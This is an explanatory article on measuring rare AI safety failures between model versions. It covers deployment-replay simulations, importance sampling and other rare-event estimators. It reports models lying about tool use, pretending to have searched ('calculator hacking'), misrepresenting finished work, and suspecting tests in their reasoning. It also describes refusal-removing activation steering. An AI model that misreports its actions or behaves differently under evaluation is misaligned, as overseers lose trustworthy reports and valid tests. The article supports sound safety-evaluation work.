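The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. A GPT-5 grader checked them for 20 behaviors, ranging from harassment to false claims of having finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. People with something to hide may prefer temporary chats, so the measured rates could be too low for some crimes.

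Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. For conventional test suites, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Did it get the direction right?

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of deliberately hard prompts, for nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three version changes, this gave 27 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. Of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7.

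The second result is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on five of the 13 cases in which only the simulation was right. There were no cases in which only the hard prompts were right. The coin-toss calculation for paired results gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 for that split. Three of the five cases are extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures from any version and so provided no forecast. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, only the simulation was right in six and only the hard prompts were right in two, which gives a p-value of 0.29.

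The forecasts for the first two version changes were also retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the outcome, and each method got 7 of 9 directions right.

Before a release, a developer can't know which real rates will change by 1.5 times, but does know how large a change the simulation forecasts. According to the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those. Both errors involved GPT-5.2. In one, the simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime) would fall by more than half, but it rose by a quarter in real traffic.

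### The forecast that nothing will change

A forecast that takes much less computation is to assume that every behavior will stay as common as it was in the previous version. This can't predict any regression, but it is a useful baseline for judging the size of forecast errors. The simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than this baseline.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulated rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. Simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that preserves their order will correlate well. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors, the simulation has a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual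 rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87, also with a median error of about 1.5.

The formal test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed data. For a forecast rate $p$ and $k$ failures in $n$ replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\left[k\ln p+(n-k)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. Williams and colleagues took the difference between the two forecasts' scores for each behavior and averaged it over all 20. They then asked how often an average at least as favorable to the simulation would arise if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the data gave no support to the claim that the simulation was better.

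This result mostly reflects the common behaviors, so the p-value of 0.66 is very weak evidence either way about rare harms. Under this rule, the penalty for forecasting half the true rate is about 0.19 times that rate. That penalty is 70 times as large for fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000 replies, as for extremism, at 4.6. Three behaviors had far larger score differences than most of the others. Lying about tools, such as inventing a search result, rose from 65 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. The simulation's forecast of 198 was close to the outcome, while a developer who assumed no change would have missed the tripling. But the simulation forecast 127 for fabricated facts, further from the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate of 268, and it badly underestimated a behavior called calculator hacking.

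The simulation was generally more useful for behaviors whose rates had changed more. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less.

### What the researchers had promised in advance

Williams and colleagues *preregistered* their GPT-5.4 forecasts, meaning they publicly filed the predictions and the tests before seeing the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcome until April 21.

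They then found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. A copying error had put the baseline for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues report the results for all three stages.

| Stage | Closer than "no change" | p | Closer than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
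| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcome still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. The final p-value against the hard prompts, 0.047, is below 0.05, but the researchers write that it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the data. To their credit, they published all three rows, since a reader who saw only the April forecasts would think the case against hard prompts much stronger than it is.

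### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, a behavior that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a drop to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. The model and the conversations were then both correct, so any remaining gap came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the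 simulation used a different sampling system from the one that serves users, and they have since fixed this.

The simulation did better at discovering new misbehavior. If OpenAI had run it before releasing GPT-5.1, the automated search would have found calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior and they ran the search afterward. For GPT-5.4, their search of real traffic found no new kind of misbehavior.

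OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of that model. Given the earlier underestimate, this result would be more convincing if OpenAI also showed that an older model still produces the behavior in the revised simulation.

### Did extremist content really increase?

Extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, and the earlier test gave a p-value of 0.022 for this rise. Williams and colleagues give rates per reply but sample sizes in conversations, so the test assumed one graded reply per conversation, or about 200,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

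The published tables suggest that GPT-5.2's denominator was larger than 200,000 replies. They list its production rates for the nine disallowed-content categories twice, once as raw rates and once as the baseline for the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Five of the baseline rates are higher than the raw rates by 0.1 per 100,000, and the other four are identical. Jeffreys smoothing would explain this, because the researchers applied it to their baselines and it adds half a failure to each count. With 200,000 replies, that would add 0.25 per 100,000 and change all nine figures. For four of them to stay the same, the increase must be smaller than 0.1 per 100,000, which requires more than 500,000 replies.

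Suppose, then, that GPT-5.2 failed 4 times in 500,000 replies and GPT-5.4 failed 32 times in 700,000. GPT-5.2 wrote five twelfths of the replies, so at equal rates it should have produced about 15 of the 36 failures. The chance that it produced 4 or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{36}{i}\left(\tfrac{5}{12}\right)^i\left(\tfrac{7}{12}\right)^{36-i}\approx 0.00007$$

which doubles to a two-sided p-value of about 0.0001. The rate ratio is 5.7, with an approximate 95% interval from 2.0 to 16. Under the smaller denominator the interval started just above 1. The assumption about the denominator therefore changes the evidence from suggestive to strong.

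Even the smaller p-value is evidence only that the rate differed between the two samples, not that the model caused the difference. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation, extremist content rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. The rest of the increase may come from different conversations in March or from flaws in the simulated environment. Chance may have contributed too, since the simulated rates are also based on few failures.

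### Weeks that differ more than versions

The GPT-5.2 sample runs from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 sample from March 12 to March 26. Users may have asked for different things after the holidays or in response to the news, and the mix of users may have changed. A before-and-after comparison would count any effect of these changes as an effect of the new model.

Williams and colleagues compared how much behavior rates varied between weeks of a single deployment with how much they varied between adjacent deployments. At the median across behaviors, the weekly variation was larger. The variation between deployments was larger only above the 75th percentile, among the largest variations. For a typical behavior, then, a difference between two versions may be no larger than the difference between two weeks of the same version.

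Some of that weekly variation has causes other than users. OpenAI updated the system prompt during deployments, so the product changed even when the model didn't. Weekly samples are also small, which matters most for rare behaviors. If GPT-5.2's 500,000 replies were spread evenly over its seven and a half weeks, each week would contain about 12 hateful replies and 180 fabricated facts. The number of hateful replies could easily differ by a factor of 1.5 between two weeks by chance, since that is only one standard error. For fabricated facts, the same difference would be almost four standard errors. The published summary doesn't separate real drift from this noise, so the finding is less secure for the rarest behaviors than for common ones.

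Any real drift adds a term to the standard error of the rate ratio. Let $\tau$ be the typical relative amount by which a rate moves between measurement periods when the model hasn't changed. With $a$ failures from the old version and $b$ from the new one,

$$\text{SE}(\ln\text{ratio})\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+2\tau^2}$$

The first two terms shrink as the developer collects more failures, but the last one does not. If $\tau$ is 25%, the standard error never falls below 0.35, so a ratio below about 2 cannot be statistically significant, however many replies the developer collects.

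Much smaller drift can make a finding inconclusive. For the rise in disallowed sexual content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, sampling error alone gave an interval of 1.06 to 1.46 for the ratio. Drift of only 10% widens the interval to between 0.90 and 1.71, which includes 1, meaning no change. The simulation forecast a slight fall in this category, from 100.3 to 92.1, so it is quite possible that the model had improved and the requests had become worse.

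A developer can estimate $\tau$ from the old version's record by using the counts to calculate how much the weekly rates should scatter by chance. Any scatter beyond that is drift. Measuring both versions over several whole weeks averages out short-lived swings but doesn't remove a seasonal difference between December and March.

### The same conversations for both versions

If both versions answer the same conversations, drift doesn't affect the comparison, because the requests, the season and the grader are identical. Many of the simulation's flaws are also the same for both versions. For this reason, OpenAI changed its method for the GPT-5.6 system card and now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with old production data.

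In that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5. Disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI identified these changes using Fisher's test with a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, and did not correct for the number of behaviors it tested. It doesn't state the sample size in the text, but a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% would reach that threshold only with roughly 80,000 replies per model. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise.

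A flaw in the simulation cancels out only if it affects both models equally. If the new model relies more on a tool that works poorly in the simulation, the comparison will still be wrong. The final step of the procedure is meant to catch such problems, but OpenAI could not carry it out for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed the simulation too much since that model's system card to compare the old forecasts with the production rates.

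Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and an unreleased model can't be allowed to delete real files in a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 past coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

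OpenAI used this method to compare severe flags between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the simulation was less convincing there. OpenAI found signs in the reasoning that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of Astra's sessions and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. Excluding every task where either model showed such signs barely changed the result. Astra had 57% fewer flags than Sol on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer on the full set.

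### What replaying conversations misses

A replay keeps everything before the last reply fixed, including the old version's earlier replies. In real use, the new version writes those earlier replies too, and users respond to them. If a model is slightly more willing to joke about an ethnic group, users may then ask for jokes that go further.

The published rates for hateful content suggest that this kind of effect, or a change in users, can be large. In real traffic, the rate rose from 11.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 38.0 for GPT-5.1, a factor of 3.3. When both models were simulated on GPT-5's conversations, the rate rose only from 12.2 to 20.2. In the next comparison, apparently on GPT-5.1's own conversations, GPT-5.1's simulated rate was 37.9, almost the same as in real traffic. So about half of the rise, on a logarithmic scale, seems to have come from the conversations. For harassment, GPT-5.1's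 simulated rate was 38.6 in the first comparison and 34.2 in the second, against 70.4 in real traffic, which suggests that the simulated environment explains that gap.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. A model playing the user may not change its requests as real people do, so this result is only weak evidence that later turns don't matter.

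Random assignment of users would capture these effects. For a few weeks, the developer gives a random share of users the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. Season, news and system prompts then affect both groups alike, and any systematic difference between the groups comes from the version, including its effect on later requests. The developer should assign users rather than single messages, so that each person uses one version throughout. Replies to the same user may resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size, as repeated prompts do.

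There would usually be enough traffic to detect the change. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 1% of users would send about 25 million messages a day. Detecting a doubling in a behavior's rate from one in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million independent replies per version, which those users' messages would produce in a few hours. The main difficulty would be grading, since each version would need more than three times as many graded replies as the largest sample in OpenAI's study.

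Random assignment also exposes people to the new version before the developer knows whether it fails more often. If the failure rate doubled, the 1% group would receive about 250 extra failures a day, which may be too many if the failure is severe. It is therefore best to start with a replay before release, which can catch large regressions without exposing anyone, and then use a small randomized release to measure what the replay missed.

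### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside a company can't replay its users' conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

Estimates from WildChat differed from real production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the public data helps somewhat in predicting the direction of a change, but an outsider who relied on it would be wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

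The sample is also small for rare behaviors. By the earlier formula, 100,000 replies per version can detect a doubling with 80% power only if the base rate is at least 23.5 per 100,000. Only three of the nine disallowed-content categories were that common in GPT-5.2's production traffic: sexual content, harassment and, barely, violent wrongdoing.

The conversations are also dated. Sheahan and Carroll report that about 67% of their sample had no more than two user messages and that 3% consisted of a greeting. Few resemble the long tasks with many tools that people now give to agents. For six behaviors tied to such work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, they found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That number can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6 they report for all misaligned behaviors, so it is better evidence that a weakness exists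 than of its size. One encouraging exception is that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote them.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviors from 3.6 to 4.0. The forecasts for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts, became about three times worse.

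Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order almost matched that from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing serious misbehavior with invented scenarios. They suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that extends to serious failures, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary ones. If the second explanation is right, we can't learn much about rare and severe behavior from either ranking.

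### Once in 10 million conversations

Replaying real traffic makes a test more realistic, but rare failures remain as rare in the test as they are in real use. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues write that, with ordinary sampling, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing no such failure is about 90%, and it is still 82% if the next version fails twice as often. They suggest that future simulations could sample riskier conversations more heavily and correct for this afterward. Even that would not help if a model's new abilities create failures that old conversations never trigger.

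## Can rare failures be measured with fewer samples?

If a model fails once in 100,000 replies, direct sampling wastes nearly all the grading effort on acceptable replies. Several recent methods collect failures from a less safe model, where they are common, and use them to estimate how often the model of interest fails. Another method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to extrapolate to a large deployment. These methods can greatly reduce the number of graded replies, but their estimates usually have too much error to show whether a failure rate has doubled between two versions.

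### Importance sampling

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99.99% of the time. In 4 of every 100,000 replies it gives harmful answer A, and in 6 it gives harmful answer B, so its failure rate is 10 per 100,000. The developer also has a less safe version of the model that gives A in 20% of replies and B in 30%.

*Importance sampling* draws replies from the less safe version and gives each failure a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Here both answers have the same weight:

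$$\frac{0.00004}{0.20}=\frac{0.00006}{0.30}=0.0002$$

If 100 replies contain 50 failures, the weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by the 100 replies gives 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000, which is the correct rate. The relative standard error is about 10%, and direct sampling would take about a million replies to match it. In general, with $p$ for the original model, $q$ for the less safe one and $n$ sampled replies $y_i$, the estimate is

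$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

The developer can calculate these probabilities because a language model writes in *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe model can produce every failure that the original can.

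*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early application of rare-event estimation to language models. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With 65,536 runs per estimate, importance sampling did better than a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both did better than direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that their scoring method could not handle estimates of zero without a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Wu and Hilton themselves call single-token behaviors unrealistic, because the failures that worry people usually involve long outputs.

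### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

Now suppose the less safe version gives answer A in 50% of replies but answer B in only 0.1%. The weight of A is 0.00008 and the weight of B is 0.06, which is 750 times as large. About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 replies contains no B. The estimate is then around 4 per 100,000, less than half the true rate of 10, with a misleading 95% interval of about 3.2 to 4.8. A single B raises the estimate by 60 per 100,000, to about 64. The estimates still average 10 over many samples, but no sample of this size gives an estimate near 10.

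The developer would have trouble noticing the problem. A common check is whether a few failures account for most of the total weight, but all the weights are equal in the samples without B.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports an example of this. In one test, a single program accounted for 99.1% of the estimated failure rate. That program did not appear among 1,024 outputs sampled from a slightly more failure-prone model, and the resulting estimate was 283 times too low.

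Long replies make the weights more extreme. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small discrepancies compound. A 5% discrepancy per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so every additional 2.3 units requires about ten times as many samples.

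Grading errors can also add large weights to the estimate. In the first example, a refusal has a probability of 99.99% under the original model and 50% under the less safe one, so its weight is about 2. If the grader mistakes one refusal for a failure in a sample of 100 replies, the estimated failure rate becomes about 2%, or 200 times the true rate. A person should therefore read the failures with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

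### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the less safe version by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They compare the activity caused by harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they can blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automated search on a tenth of the requests.

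Angell and colleagues tested their method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. They compared estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request with direct counts from 10,000, and report that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires the model's weights (its internal parameters), so in practice only the developer or users of an open model can run it.

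The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates, where direct counts are too small to check the estimates. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 replies often contains no failures. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a direct count of zero from the comparison. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible direct count could confirm.

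Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when each gave only its most likely reply. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. Two versions of a model that look equally safe in a short test may therefore differ in their rare behavior.

However, each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. The model Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of about one in a million on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewrites raised it to 19%. To compare two versions on a topic, a developer would need to average over many wordings, and a few of the worst could determine the result.

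Yang and colleagues train the less safe version instead of steering it, and do not need examples of the failure. They tested more than 300 artificial events, such as the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than one in 10 million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts tools from statistical physics to the same problem, but Yang and colleagues found that its sampling method produced no failures for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

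*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use the less safe model. The method pauses partly written replies, copies those that seem likely to end in a failure and drops some of the others. Copying a reply ten times gives each copy a tenth of its weight, so the final estimate remains correct on average. The developer still needs access to the model's internal activity to choose which replies to copy.

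### Extending a line from common failures to rare ones

*Logit-path extrapolation* creates a series of blends between a model and a less safe variant by mixing the scores the two models give to every possible next token. The developer measures the failure rate in several blends where failures are common and extends the trend to the original model. The method relies on the logarithm of the failure rate following a roughly straight line across the blends. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over three equally spaced blends, and the original model is one step further, the forecast is 0.01%.

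This method doesn't weight the samples, so a single unusual failure cannot dominate the estimate. But a small error in the slope matters more the further the line extends beyond the measured blends. If the true rate falls by a factor of 1,000 between the measured blends and the original model, a 10% error in the slope puts the estimate off by a factor of 2. The method also needs token probabilities from both models.

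The method's developers report that it needs up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They measured how well it could distinguish prompts that produced a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 tries from prompts that never did. This tests ranking, so the 30-fold reduction does not show how accurate the estimated rates are.

Reichherzer and colleagues provide a more direct check. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing, and counted insecure comparisons as failures. A line fitted through four blends, using 4,096 graded outputs in total, gave failure rates within a factor of about 2.5 of those counted directly for the model before and after this training. Direct counting took roughly 87 times as many outputs. They acknowledge that this accuracy was partly luck.

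### ALE: a rate and a slope from one batch

Their own method, ALE, gets the whole line from one graded batch. It starts with the model before and after safety training, which this section will call the old and new versions, and reverses the change that the training made. If $u$ is a possible next token, the probability of $u$ in the amplified model is given by

$$\ln p_\alpha(u)=\ln p_{\text{old}}(u)+\alpha\left[\ln p_{\text{old}}(u)-\ln p_{\text{new}}(u)\right]-\text{constant}$$

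where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the new version and setting it to 0 gives the old one. Values above 0 go beyond the old version, to a model in which the suppressed failures should become more common.

To choose $\alpha$, ALE generates a few ungraded outputs at each of several values and measures how much the model has changed. The goal is to pick the value just before the failure rate stops rising steadily. In the password example, this was $\alpha=4.5$, where 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures.

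Those failures also provide the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its relative rate of change equals the average relative rate of change among the failures. ALE can calculate this for each failure from the token probabilities it already has. If $s$ is the average slope and $\alpha^*$ is the chosen position, the estimated rate at any other position $\beta$ is

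$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the counts, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. On the same 32 rates, ALE had a median error of a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four blends that used the same number of graded outputs. ALE mainly reduces the amount of grading, since it also generates up to a few thousand ungraded outputs per case.

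All the tests used short pieces of code from one 8-billion-parameter model. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail, and this rule excluded one further pair of versions. Without it, the estimates for that pair would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The rule is sensible, but Reichherzer and colleagues added it after collecting the direct counts for that pair, so its success there is not an independent test.

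### Forecasting the worst prompts

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* deals with failures that are rare for a different reason. Only a few prompts are dangerous, and a small test is likely to miss them. The method estimates the probability of failure for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest estimates to the highest probability expected in a larger set of prompts.

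The extrapolation assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability among the prompts falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a failure once in a million replies, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third at each step. The forecast is 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or about one failure in 460 replies, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about one in 60.

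In tests involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the measured result. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities. Outsiders can estimate each prompt's failure rate by sampling it repeatedly, but this takes many replies.

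A developer could run the forecast for two versions and compare the results. The closest test in the paper used forecasts to predict which of two models that generated attack prompts would find the more effective attack within a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

The forecast also concerns the failure rate on the worst prompt, which may change in a different direction from the average failure rate. A new version could remove the most effective attack and still fail slightly more often on millions of ordinary requests. The forecast is valid only if the test prompts come from the same population as real ones, so it does not cover changes in users' requests after release.

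### Can these estimates detect a change between versions?

An error of a factor of three is tolerable when a developer wants to know whether a behavior occurs once in 1,000 replies or once in 100,000, but it is a serious problem when the developer wants to compare two versions. If the estimate for the old version is three times too low and the estimate for the new version is three times too high, a behavior that had not changed would appear to have become nine times as common.

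Errors will usually be smaller than this worst case. On the short code expressions that Reichherzer and colleagues tested, ALE's estimates typically scattered around the direct counts by a factor of 1.78. If two independent estimates each have that much scatter, and the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 95% margin for their ratio is a factor of about 5. By the earlier power calculation, a change would have to be about tenfold for this comparison to detect it 80% of the time. The comparison would easily detect a hundredfold rise, but it would usually miss a 1.5-fold rise or the two- to threefold changes in hateful content between GPT-5 releases.

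A developer can usually confirm a rise that large, such as from one in 100,000 replies to one in 1,000, with the roughly 7,900 direct trials per version calculated earlier. The estimate that needs fewer samples is most useful here for choosing which of many behaviors to test directly.

Averaging over 20 prompts could lower the smallest detectable change from about tenfold to about 1.7-fold, if errors are independent and the relative change is the same on every prompt. This would take about 41,000 graded outputs (1,024 per prompt for each version), far fewer than direct sampling needs when the failure rate is one in 100,000. But averaging cannot remove an error that affects every prompt in the same way, such as the error that arises when a less safe model never produces the new version's typical failure.

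### Reading both versions from the same batch

ALE has a possible advantage because it can estimate both versions' rates from one batch. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives

$$\frac{\hat P(-1)}{\hat P(0)}=e^{-s}$$

The failure rate measured in the amplified model cancels out of the ratio, so an unusually high or low failure count in that model does not affect the ratio. Errors in the slope also affect the ratio less than they affect either rate. In the password example, where $\alpha^*=4.5$, a slope error of 0.2 would make the old rate wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the new rate by a factor of 3.0, but the ratio by a factor of only 1.2.

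If the path is curved, the resulting error cancels less completely in the ratio of the new rate to the old. A steady bend that puts the old rate off by a factor of 2 puts the new rate off by a factor of 2.8, which leaves the ratio off by a factor of 1.4.

The published results allow a small test. For five pairs of versions that wrote complete functions, Reichherzer and colleagues report both versions' directly measured failure rates and the two estimates from the same batch. The next table shows how many times lower the new version's failure rate was, calculated from these figures. "Extrapolated" is ALE's main estimate, and "reweighted" is the estimate from applying importance sampling to the same failures.

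| Task | Direct rate per 100,000, old → new | Direct fall | Extrapolated fall | Reweighted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a YAML file | 429 → 10 | 43 times | 73 times | 5 times |
| Checking a login token | 1,406 → 112 | 13 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| Encrypting data | 391 → 12 | 33 times | 125 times | 3,300 times |
| Generating a key | 723 → 9 | 80 times | 52 times | 94 times |
| Handling a search pattern | 2,891 → 19 | 150 times | 92 times | 141 times |

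The extrapolated ratios were off by factors of 1.1 to 3.8, with a median of 1.6. In four pairs, both rates were too high, so dividing one by the other removed some of the error. In the YAML task, the old version's rate was too high and the new version's was too low, so dividing compounded the errors. Noise in the direct counts, some as low as five failures, could explain three of the five discrepancies.

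This is encouraging but weak evidence that the errors cancel. In all five pairs, $\alpha^*$ was below 1, so close to the old version that a slope error affects the ratio more than the old rate. The true rate also fell at least 12-fold in every pair, because of training that targeted the failure. The pairs therefore don't show whether ALE could detect a 1.5-fold change.

ALE is also poorly suited to detecting whether anything changed. It gives no extrapolated estimate when the slope is zero or negative, so every ratio it reports shows a lower failure rate for the version assumed to be safer. A developer looking for a safety regression would have to reverse the direction and amplify the new version's differences from the old one. Reichherzer and colleagues did this with three checkpoints deliberately trained to fail, but an ordinary release may make one behavior worse and another better. A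 developer who tries both directions and reports whichever produces an estimate will tend to find a change even when there is none.

Amplifying the differences between the new version and the old one can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a model trained on data in which 5% of the medical advice was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 replies, and the amplified model did so about once in 30. Goodfire warns that this technique finds behaviors but does not measure how common they are. A developer could use it to list possible regressions and then measure each one separately.

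### When the less safe model fails in different ways

All the methods that borrow failures from a less safe model can misestimate the failure rate if that model fails differently from the version being measured. In the YAML task, safety training taught the model to use a safe file loader. The new version's few remaining failures were programs that used that loader but mishandled an error, and the amplified model rarely wrote such programs. For one new version, reweighting gave a rate 11 times too high. For another, trained slightly longer, reweighting gave a rate about 24 times too low, and extrapolation gave one about 8 times too low.

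This is particularly dangerous when comparing releases, because a new version may introduce a kind of failure that the less safe model seldom produces, and the estimate would then miss the regression. Reichherzer and colleagues could measure the overlap only because they had already collected failures directly, and developers use these methods to avoid doing that. A partial safeguard is to build several less safe models in different ways and check whether they give similar estimates.

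ALE and logit-path extrapolation also require both models to have the same *tokenizer*, the component that divides text into tokens. If a developer changes the tokenizer between releases, the two models no longer share a list of possible next tokens, and the developer cannot blend their scores directly. Angell and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it makes a less safe version of each release separately. But the two estimates have separate errors, so the developer loses the possible benefit of a shared batch.

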